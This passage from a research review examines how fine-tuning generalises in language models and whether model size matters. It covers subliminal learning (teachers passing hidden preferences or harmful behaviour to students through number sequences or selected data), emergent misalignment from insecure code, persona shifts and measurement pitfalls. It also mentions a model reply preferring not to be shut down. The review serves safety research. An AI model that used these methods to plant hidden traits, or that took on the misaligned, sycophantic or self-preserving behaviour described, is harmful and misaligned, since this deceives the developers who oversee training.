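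They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen, the student named them 50.4% of the time. When the team removed the system prompt for the test, the same student named them only 12.9% of the time. Switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" also removed most of the effect. The student seems to have attached the preference to a word present throughout its training.

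*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputed the findings on rank. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at every rank. In the usual set-up, where the LoRA constant α equals the rank, low ranks need a higher learning rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was no longer weak at low ranks. It was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

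The weakness at high ranks depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank tested and those trained with full fine-tuning acquired the preference strongly. Full fine-tuning needed a million sequences to transfer a preference for dogs. Repeating sequences was much less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed less transfer than after two passes through 25,800.

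So subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but the highest figures are higher than ordinary training would produce. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer, excluding students that stopped writing coherently. A developer would be more likely to choose the rate that best predicts unseen data. When the team chose rates that way, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. They also tested students with the same default system prompt used in training, so they didn't test the finding about prompts.

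Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to the model, and that a student is more likely to learn it when the student can't easily fit the numbers in more complicated ways. At rank 128 with 10,000 sequences, the preference didn't transfer at all, but adding a penalty that keeps the LoRA weights small raised the rate to about 80%. A more complex trait, answering in French whenever a question contained a female name, needed a slightly higher rank and transferred best at ranks 3 to 8.

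Penalising a student model for changing its predictions on the training text has the opposite effect to limiting its weights. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, applied this penalty most heavily at the start of training. Across five models, it cut the average rise in the teacher's preference among students from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. This may be because the penalty stops the student from copying the teacher's slight bias in choosing numbers, while a limit on the weights does not.

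### How numbers carry a preference

Most of the numbers a teacher writes would be the same whichever animal it preferred. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of preferences to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Training only on those positions preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. In a test with owls, five tokens per sequence accounted on average for about 67% of the total difference the owl prompt made to the sequence's probability.

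Removing these tokens could be a defence. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that this was the most effective filter for most animals and models. But researchers need versions of the teacher with other preferences to find the tokens, and they won't have those versions if they don't know what trait to look for.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is but don't explain how a few unusual numbers lead to a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning in effect adds a steering vector to the student's internal state. They measured how the owl-style prompt shifts the teacher's internal state on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts became more alike during training. In students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the similarity stayed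 at about 0.1, where 1 is identical.

They then tested whether these vectors cause the effect:

- Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with its system prompt still in place, almost eliminated transfer.
- Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt produced numbers that did transfer the preference.
- Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of its new preference.

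On this account, the vector makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student is trained only on the numbers, but the easiest way to match them is to learn the whole vector, including the preference for owls. The effect on numbers is specific to one model, which would explain why a different model doesn't learn the preference. Students also learned random, meaningless vectors, with no recognisable change in their preferences.

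The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the original model, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering did not produce preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire them. But Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model, using rank 1 and a tuned learning rate. The prediction may therefore hold only for particular training settings.

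### Transfer between model families

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects without having a teacher write anything. They start with an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They then choose a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls", and give each pair a score:

w = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

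The score measures how much the system prompt increases the teacher's preference for r⁺. Suppose the preferred response to a question about budgeting has a log-probability 2 higher than the rejected response, and the owl prompt widens the gap to 3. The pair then scores 1, although neither response mentions owls. The team's method, logit-linear selection, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the system prompt. In one case, the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, and the student learned to do so although the original dataset contained no Spanish.

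The method relies on an approximation:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ turns each training example into a vector and φ does the same for each system prompt. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but their vectors still point slightly towards or away from the owl vector. If the researchers select only the examples whose vectors point towards it, the small contributions add up.

Suppose each selected example pushes the student by 0.01 towards owls and by 1 in some random direction. After n examples, the push towards owls is 0.01n, while the random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √n. The two are equal at 10,000 examples, and at a million the owl push is ten times larger. Repeating the same examples increases both by the same factor, which may partly explain why Feng and colleagues needed new sequences.

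These effects cross model families, unlike most transfer through numbers. So does "phantom transfer", in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) passed on preferences through filtered answers to ordinary requests. Text can carry associations that many models share. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the answers meant to spread a liking for Catholicism. When a newer model filtered the data more strictly, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. Phantom transfer therefore probably depends partly on meaning and is closer to the persona shifts than the owl experiment is.

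Number sequences can occasionally carry a trait between model families too. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data with the same settings named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

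### Traits that land nearby

A student can also acquire a trait that is close to the teacher's but not the same. For *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers each of 30 colours, cities or animals as a favourite, and measured how training on their outputs changed the student's probability of naming every item in that group of 30. Each entry in the resulting trait-transfer matrix is

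SL(z, z′) = average of log [P_after(z′) / P_before(z′)]

where z is the teacher's favourite, z′ is the student's possible answer, and the average is over ten questions. If training on data from an emerald-loving teacher raises "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.2% and "green" from 2% to 6%, the entries are 0.69 and 1.10, so green has gained more. Zhao and Zhong did find a larger gain for green than for emerald in one experiment.

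The teacher's favourite answer gained the most in 222 of 900 cases. There were 30 possible answers, so it would have come first in about 30 cases by chance. Some other answer gained more in the remaining 678 cases, but the gains were concentrated among related answers in all 30 set-ups. Transfer is therefore real but often imprecise, and a test that counts only the teacher's exact favourite will miss part of it. All five models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models transfer traits more precisely.

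### Comparisons across sizes

Yanagisawa and colleagues provide the best comparison of model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on data from a teacher of the same size. They tested 12 favourite animals with number sequences and eight with written solutions to maths problems. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability that the model names the teacher's favourite. The medians are calculated from the figures for each animal.

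| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, average | −0.2 (± 1.1) | +3.4 (± 5.0) | +9.1 (± 4.7) |
| Numbers, median animal | +0.15 | +1.1 | +0.25 |
| Numbers, eagle | +0.5 | +51.2 | +29.8 |
| Numbers, panda | +0.4 | +1.1 | +42.5 |
| Numbers, dog | −5.9 | −13.5 | −8.4 |
| Maths solutions, average | +1.07 (± 0.92) | +1.03 (± 3.19) | +0.32 (± 1.27) |

With number sequences, average transfer rises with model size, and the difference between the smallest and largest models is clear. But the median barely changes, so the rise comes from a few animals. In the largest model, the scores for dragons, cats, eagles and pandas rose by 15 to 43 points, while those for the other eight animals changed by between −8.4 and +3.3. With maths solutions, there is no sign that transfer rises with model size.

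The table also shows why reporting only the traits that transferred can mislead. A study of pandas alone would have found that transfer rises steeply with model size, while one of eagles alone would have found a peak at 3 billion parameters. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the traits in advance and reporting all of them, as Yanagisawa and colleagues did for these animals.

Even the rise in the average may not be an effect of the student's size. The team used the same rank and learning rate for all three models, and Feng and colleagues' results show how much both can matter. Larger students also had larger teachers, which may have left a stronger signal in the numbers they generated.

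Other comparisons don't support a trend:

- *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in Llama students with either 3 or 8 billion parameters, even after tuning the learning rate.
- *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the smaller one showed the largest single effect, for pandas.
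- Cloud and colleagues found the effect in both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, so it doesn't require the largest model in the series. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, though, and nano's score changed when the team used a different set of animals.

Differences between model families are easier to see. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' maths experiment, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters rose by 13.3 points, far more than any of the Qwen models. With numbers, it rose by only 2.2 points, less than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. König, Kazmi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models whose teachers they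 had steered towards harmful behaviour. Qwen2.5 students acquired up to 61% of the teacher's shift, compared with 25% to 32% for Llama 2.

The evidence so far therefore doesn't establish a size trend. When a model shows no effect, the training data may still carry the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports a method that approximately recovers the teacher's system prompt from the numbers, even when fine-tuning on those numbers hardly changes the student's preferences.

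The owl experiment can't easily separate the effect of the student's size from that of the teacher's, because the two usually have to be copies of the same model. Logit-linear selection and phantom transfer avoid this problem, since one dataset can affect students from several families. In early phantom-transfer experiments, four students with 4 to 14 billion parameters trained on data from a single teacher, and the smallest seemed to pick up the preferences least. Those students came from three families, so the difference may not be due to size. A fairer test would train several sizes of one family on the same selected data, with the learning rate tuned for each.

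## Why might size make inferences broader?

Experiments on acting on facts and on describing habits give weak evidence that larger models draw broader inferences. The reversal experiments show no such trend, and there is too little evidence on personas and subliminal learning to tell. The positive results would be easier to believe if there were a good reason to expect them. Research on how models learn suggests four possible explanations for broad inferences, only some of which imply a trend with size. Larger models may connect texts by theme instead of wording, or have the capacity to learn rarer patterns. Fine-tuning may cause the same broad change in a model of any size, or it may change the model's estimate of what kind of character is speaking.

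### From shared words to shared themes

Suppose a model writes that it would rather not be shut down, and researchers want to know which training texts made it likely to write that. They could retrain the model with an extra copy of each text in turn, but this would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training text z and an output with log-probability f, the estimate is

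influence = ∇f · H⁻¹g

Here g is the direction in which training on z moves the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that makes the output more likely. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters move in each direction. A text has a large influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the output more likely and barely raises the loss on the rest of the data. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7.

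*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the 20 passages with the most influence on the shutdown reply all shared short strings of words with it but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America and contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

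The pattern was similar for a joke reply that made Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the text, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's included political satire and parodies of public figures.

English passages also had more influence on outputs in other languages in larger models. The team took the ten English passages with the most influence on each of two English outputs, then translated the outputs into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew gradually with model size, an increase that shared wording can't explain.

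If fine-tuning works the same way, training a large model on one subject should affect its answers on other subjects with the same theme. A small model's answers to distant questions may also change, but for worse reasons, such as a shared word. That could be why the 3-billion-parameter model with an implanted false belief also changed control beliefs that it should have kept. So this explanation predicts that the connections larger models make will be more sensible, which counting changed answers may not show.

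Greater abstraction doesn't help with everything. For simple facts, such as the Consumer Price Index measuring inflation, even the smallest model's influential passages often contained the fact itself. A passage's influence also fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the question and answer, which fits the reversal curse.

The method's estimates cover only some of the parameters in each layer. They also describe small changes around the trained model, so they would miss any large reorganisation during training. Grosse and colleagues print a passage and its score for both the smallest and the largest model in five cases. The largest model's score was lower in all five, for example 0.126 against 0.681. A larger model may therefore connect a text to more distant outputs while each text changes it less.

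### Room for rare patterns

Larger models also learn things that smaller ones never pick up, even with much more training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain this with a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, and the value of keeping a feature is

u = πλ

where π is how often the task appears in training and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

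Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and that in each task the features have λ values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, while one with room for five also includes the rare task's best feature. More data doesn't help the smaller network, because the order of the values stays the same.

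The small network learns a little each time the rare task appears in training, but updates for common tasks overwrite that learning before the task appears again. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are too weak to overwrite what it learns about the rare task.

Huang and colleagues then tested this in language models by pretraining five models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters from OLMo, a family of open models with public training data. They inserted artificial tasks into the ordinary text, such as comparing two symbols according to a hidden order. When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the comparison task, and they could also compare pairs they had never seen. Performance fell when the team kept the total number of examples the same but put them in larger, less frequent batches, as expected if models forget between batches.

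The team also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the task's direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The alignment averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide variation, and was close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task much more in the smaller model.

These results are about pretraining, where rare examples compete with much more text of other kinds. In narrow fine-tuning, the examples are all of the same kind, so little overwrites what the model learns. Larger models' better retention should therefore matter only when researchers mix in other data, for example when half the training set is ordinary web pages.

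The knowledge each model has before fine-tuning does carry over. A larger model is more likely to have learned how a nineteenth-century naturalist writes, and fine-tuning on 208 bird names can't bring out a character that the model never learned. On this view, size should broaden inferences that depend on obscure knowledge and make little difference to the rest.

But the finding about interference suggests that larger models should draw narrower inferences. If updates disturb each other less in a larger model, training it on bird names should have less effect on its answers about medicine or politics. Spare capacity gives a model a wider range of distant topics to connect with its training data, but also more room to store the data as a special case.

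### Switching between copying and generalising

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, also attribute larger models' better generalisation to capacity, but they found that this generalisation comes and goes during pretraining. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), mainly from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models.

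In one test, the prompt contains simple addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem's answer breaks the sequence, so a model gets it right only if it does the arithmetic instead of copying the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion word fragments of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. The 7-billion-parameter model copied more often, and on a similar letter-counting test it stayed near 0% throughout pretraining.

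The model's inferences beyond a persona's name were also unstable during training. With 90 facts about Hitler in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model gave his name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion word fragments of training onwards. But its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

Wen and colleagues think that the parts of a network that generalise compete for limited capacity with simpler parts learned earlier, and that the most recent training data determines which prevail. When they continued pretraining a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on text chosen to favour either copying or generalising, the model settled into whichever behaviour the text favoured. This supports their claim about data, but the competition for capacity is still a conjecture.

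This work is more directly relevant to fine-tuning, because the team also fine-tuned the checkpoints on hidden functions, hidden cities and insecure code. The ability to name the function or city appeared and disappeared between checkpoints. Training on the same insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less misaligned.

How broadly a model generalises from fine-tuning therefore depends on its state when fine-tuning starts. Larger models seem to be in a generalising state more often, so they should draw broader inferences on average. But checkpoints vary so much that a smaller model could easily draw broader inferences than a larger one in any single comparison.

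### One added direction

Another explanation, which doesn't require a large model, starts from the fixed steering vector that Wang and colleagues found behind much of Gemma 3's out-of-context reasoning. They looked at what a single-layer LoRA correction added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every task they examined, the additions lay along almost the same line. A correction trained on risky choices was therefore also active while the model processed the Trafalgar passage.

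For a model trained to choose the safe option, the vocabulary entries closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The team also trained a vector directly, without LoRA, and this worked at least as well on the tasks where LoRA succeeded.

This would make a broad change the simplest one. A model can prefer caution everywhere just by adding the same list of numbers to its internal state each time. Preferring caution only in financial decisions takes an extra step, because the model also has to recognise those decisions and add the numbers only then. If the training data contains nothing but financial decisions, the extra step doesn't improve any prediction, so training doesn't push the model to learn it.

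A small model should also be able to make this change if it already represents the concept. The evidence is fairly good. A rank-1 correction was enough for a 9-billion-parameter model to describe its preference for risk, and a similar vector seems to carry preferences in subliminal learning. Ye and colleagues also found thousands of datasets with side effects in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. If so, size would matter mainly when small models lack the concept.

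The explanation works less well for habits that depend on context. For the hidden cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name, so the model was still attaching a concept to a particular word. They also trained models to take risks only after a trigger. The models learned to do this but couldn't report the trigger, whether the team used LoRA or a vector.

There is also reason to doubt that simple solutions usually generalise better. In an earlier version of their work, Wen and colleagues tested several measures of how complex a model's solution is. The measures' average correlations with generalisation were 0.45 to 0.54, but a random measure reached 0.4 because the team chose the best layer for each measure. Checkpoints that generalised well could have either simple or complex internal activity. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, since it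 could still change a model with complex activity in a simple way.

### Strength and breadth

If fine-tuning mostly adds one vector, stronger training should make the behaviour more common inside and outside the training domain together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* tested this relationship in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained them to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user, varied the training settings, and fitted the line

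Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time gives unsafe home-repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home-repair rate rises to 54%.

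For each pair of domains, models from different families fell close to a single line relating how strongly they had learned the behaviour to how far it spread. The behaviour usually spread about as far in a model with 14 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion if both had learned it equally strongly. This suggests that larger models may seem to draw broader inferences only because they have learned their training examples better.

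The range of sizes is too narrow to settle the question, and there were exceptions. When the researchers trained models on extreme sports and tested them on medicine, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

How broadly a model generalizes also depends on which layers are trained. When the researchers trained only three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Steering vectors didn't show this decline with depth, so fine-tuning isn't fully equivalent to adding a vector.

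### Choosing between personas

A broad change can also be seen as a reasonable conclusion about who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a pretrained model as able to simulate many characters. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about which character the assistant is, and favours the characters most likely to have given that answer. This would explain why training on insecure code has no broad effect when the user requests the code for a class, since a helpful programmer would also write it then.

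An invented example shows how Bayes' rule makes this idea precise. Suppose training on old bird names leaves two plausible readings, a broad one in which the assistant lives in the nineteenth century and a narrow one in which it is a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds. Pretraining data contains text by many nineteenth-century writers and by hardly anyone with that quirk, so the model starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the broad reading.

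The narrow reading predicts the training answers slightly better, because a real nineteenth-century writer would sometimes choose a name that is still in use. Say it gives each answer a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.8 on the broad reading. After n examples, the odds in favour of the broad reading are

100 × (0.8/0.9)ⁿ

The odds favour the broad reading by about 31 to 1 after 10 examples and are roughly even after 39. They favour the narrow reading from the 40th example on, by more than 100 to 1 after 80.

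A larger model could change either part of this calculation. It may have a better grasp of the nineteenth century as a coherent outlook, which would raise the starting odds of the broad reading. It may also know more about which bird names people used then, and so give less probability to answers that leave out every name still in use. The table shows how many examples the model would need before it favoured the narrow reading.

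| Starting odds for the broad reading | Probability of each answer (narrow, broad) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 59 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.9, 0.75 | 26 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.9, 0.75 | 38 |

Raising only the starting odds makes the broad reading last longer, while sharpening only the evidence makes it fade sooner. In the last row, the two changes almost cancel out. The Bayesian account could therefore fit a trend that rises, falls or stays flat with model size, and Marks and colleagues leave its dependence on scale for further work.

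The account does better at predicting which data will have broad effects. The modern bird names in Clarke and colleagues' data strengthened the persona by ruling out the narrow reading that the model gives old names to everyone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment instead of diluting it. An exception that covers only medicine can't explain bad advice on other subjects.

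The same study found that four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions already in the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept these directions out of the model's internal activity during training, broad misalignment didn't appear, and adding them to the original model produced it. This fits both the steering-vector and persona explanations.

The two explanations may describe the same process. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that adding a steering vector multiplies a model's odds by a constant factor. In the bird example, a vector that multiplied the odds by ten would have the same effect as starting at 1,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

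But real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. GPT-4.1 still had its nineteenth-century persona after training on 208 old bird names, far more than the 40 in the example. Either the persona's starting odds were enormous, the names barely distinguished the two readings, or training doesn't weight evidence as Bayes' rule does. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what a model already contains, and mention small models that seem to learn new chess skills from fine-tuning.

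Fine-tuning may also damage the characters a model can represent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how models answered questionnaires in different roles before and after harmful fine-tuning, and found signs that the characters became cruder and less varied. A model that can represent only crude characters may be unable to represent a modern speaker with one odd habit. If small models are more limited in this way even before fine-tuning, they could generalise more broadly than large ones, because the narrow interpretation isn't available to them.

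## What could create or hide a size trend?

Theories of why size should matter allow the breadth of inferences to rise, fall or stay flat as models grow, so only experiments can settle the question. In most experiments so far, something else changed along with size. For instance, some models learned their training examples more thoroughly than others or were better at the test. These differences can create a trend unrelated to breadth or hide a real one.

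### Training strength

Many studies of open models use the same LoRA rank for every model size, so the adapter is smaller relative to the weight matrix in wider models. For a square matrix of width d, an adapter of rank r has 2r/d times as many parameters as the matrix. At rank 32, that is 1.56% for a matrix 4,096 wide and 0.78% for one 8,192 wide. Keeping the percentage constant would require doubling the rank to 64 for the wider matrix.

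If the adapter were too small to hold the training data, the larger model might learn less of it, which would hide a real trend. This is unlikely with narrow datasets. Thinking Machines counted about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also cited estimates that a network can store 2 bits per parameter and that a word fragment of text carries about 1 bit. By those estimates, even a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million word fragments, while 208 bird names contain a few thousand at most.

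A low rank could also create a size trend, because a model with little capacity to learn a special case may learn a general change instead. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code at several ranks. At 32 billion parameters, broad misalignment peaked at rank 1, while higher ranks mainly made the model write more insecure code. At 7 and 14 billion, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Misalignment would therefore rise steeply with size in a comparison at rank 1, and less steeply in one at a high rank. The dispute between Nief and colleagues and Feng and colleagues showed that part of a rank effect can come from the learning rate, so the safest remedy is to test several ranks at each size and tune the learning rate for each.

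The best learning rate also depends on size. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* that, in the usual LoRA set-up, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's width. A rate tuned for a model 4,096 wide would be about 41% too high for one 8,192 wide. In their tests of this set-up on a 1-billion-parameter model, training broke down when the rate was only slightly above the best one. Using one fixed rate therefore trains larger models relatively harder, which would tend to create a size trend. If the rate is far too high, it would tend to break the largest model and hide a trend.

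Adjusting the learning rate by a rule of thumb is better, but the rules conflict. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in models of every size. The company's own manual, *LoRA Primer*, gives a factor of 20 to 100, depending on model size.

Published recipes vary in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) lists one rank, one learning rate and one random seed for models of different sizes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used lower learning rates for 70-billion-parameter models than for models of 7 to 20 billion, and usually more passes through the data (seven instead of two for emergent misalignment). That is sensible engineering, but a difference between those sizes could come from the extra passes. In the chatbot experiments, Berglund and colleagues set the GPT-3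 learning rate to 40% of OpenAI's pretraining rate, which OpenAI kept secret, and didn't tune it for these experiments, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the four sizes were trained equally well.

The number of training steps could also create a size trend. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during a single pass through the insecure code. By step 8 of 40, their largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the coding habit but showed no detectable broad misalignment. The misalignment appeared during the remaining steps. If larger models learn the examples sooner, training every model for the same number of steps gives the larger ones more time to overtrain.

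Training settings can affect results as much as model size appears to. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the gap in alignment scores between copies trained on secure and insecure code fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model still learned 97.7% of the task. GPT-4o's gap went from the second-largest of the 13 models to smaller than the average for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

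One remedy is to compare models that have learned the training data equally well, even if that takes different training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually rose with the logarithm of the drop in training loss, a measure of prediction error on the training examples. Changing the learning schedule made little difference once they accounted for loss. This supports matching models on loss, although they mostly tested this relationship within individual models of 32 billion parameters.

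Loss is an imperfect way to match models of different sizes, because a larger model usually predicts text better before fine-tuning starts. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and a large model's falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The large model may have learned much less of the new habit, even though both end at the same loss. It is probably better to match models on how often they show the habit on new prompts from the training domain, as the study of persona slopes did.

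### Ability at the test

A larger model may simply be better at the task that researchers use to detect the inference. Berglund and colleagues checked for this in the chatbot experiments by also testing their models with the description in the prompt.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the description only in training | 10% | 17% |
| Accuracy with the description in the prompt | 50% | 85% |
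| First figure divided by the second | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the large model does 1.7 times as well as the small one after learning the description through training. It also does 1.7 times as well when the description is in the prompt. In both models, training on the description works a fifth as well as putting it in the prompt, so the whole size trend comes from skill at the task.

The correction assumes that success requires two steps, retrieving the description and carrying it out, and that the prompt version measures only the second. In their actual experiments, Berglund and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of accuracy widened from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, but the ratio didn't change consistently with size. They thought less noisy experiments on much larger models would help. The prompt version also included worked examples of following other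 instructions, which the other version lacked, so the two versions differ in more than where the description appears.

The ratio is also unreliable when a small model can barely do the task. If a model scores 6% with the description in the prompt, a change from 2% to 3% without it moves the ratio from 0.33 to 0.50. Tasks that every model size can do are safer. For their second set of tasks, Berglund and colleagues kept only those that the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 performed well with instructions in the prompt. They still found a trend, but two of their models were smaller than this one and may not have been able to do the tasks.

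Another option is to use a test that requires almost no skill, such as the tests on teachers and reversed facts. The size trend in those tests was weak or absent.

### Measuring the change

A model's base rate can distort a comparison even after researchers subtract it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But initial alignment hardly predicted the gap between copies trained on insecure and secure code (−0.15), so much of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. If larger models start out better aligned, comparing each one only with its original version would create a size trend. Comparing it with a control copy trained on ordinary answers would largely remove that trend.

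Cut-offs can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a correct answer is five word fragments long and a model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of an exact match is p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Small models look incapable even though accuracy on each fragment rises steadily with model size.

Statistical significance is a cut-off too. Schreiber and Goldstein called misalignment consistent if it was significant in both training runs. Only models above 200 billion parameters qualified, so they suggested a size threshold. The table gives the gap between the secure and insecure copies for four of their models.

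| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | Consistent |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | Inconsistent |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 | None |

Llama 3.1 had a larger average gap than Qwen3 but did not receive the label because its first run had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of cutoff. Reporting the size of each effect with its uncertainty avoids this problem.

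Sampling can also hide a change. Suppose four models of increasing size choose a risky option with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 45% and 60%. If researchers record only each model's most likely answer, the first three appear never to choose the risky option and the fourth appears always to choose it. Random sampling is better but can miss rare behaviour. A tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% would be hard to see in 100 replies, because a model with the 1% rate would produce no cases in more than a third of such samples. When the answer is short, researchers can read its probability directly from the model.

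Judge models add errors of their own. If the true rate of a behaviour is θ, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that a judge will report as

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

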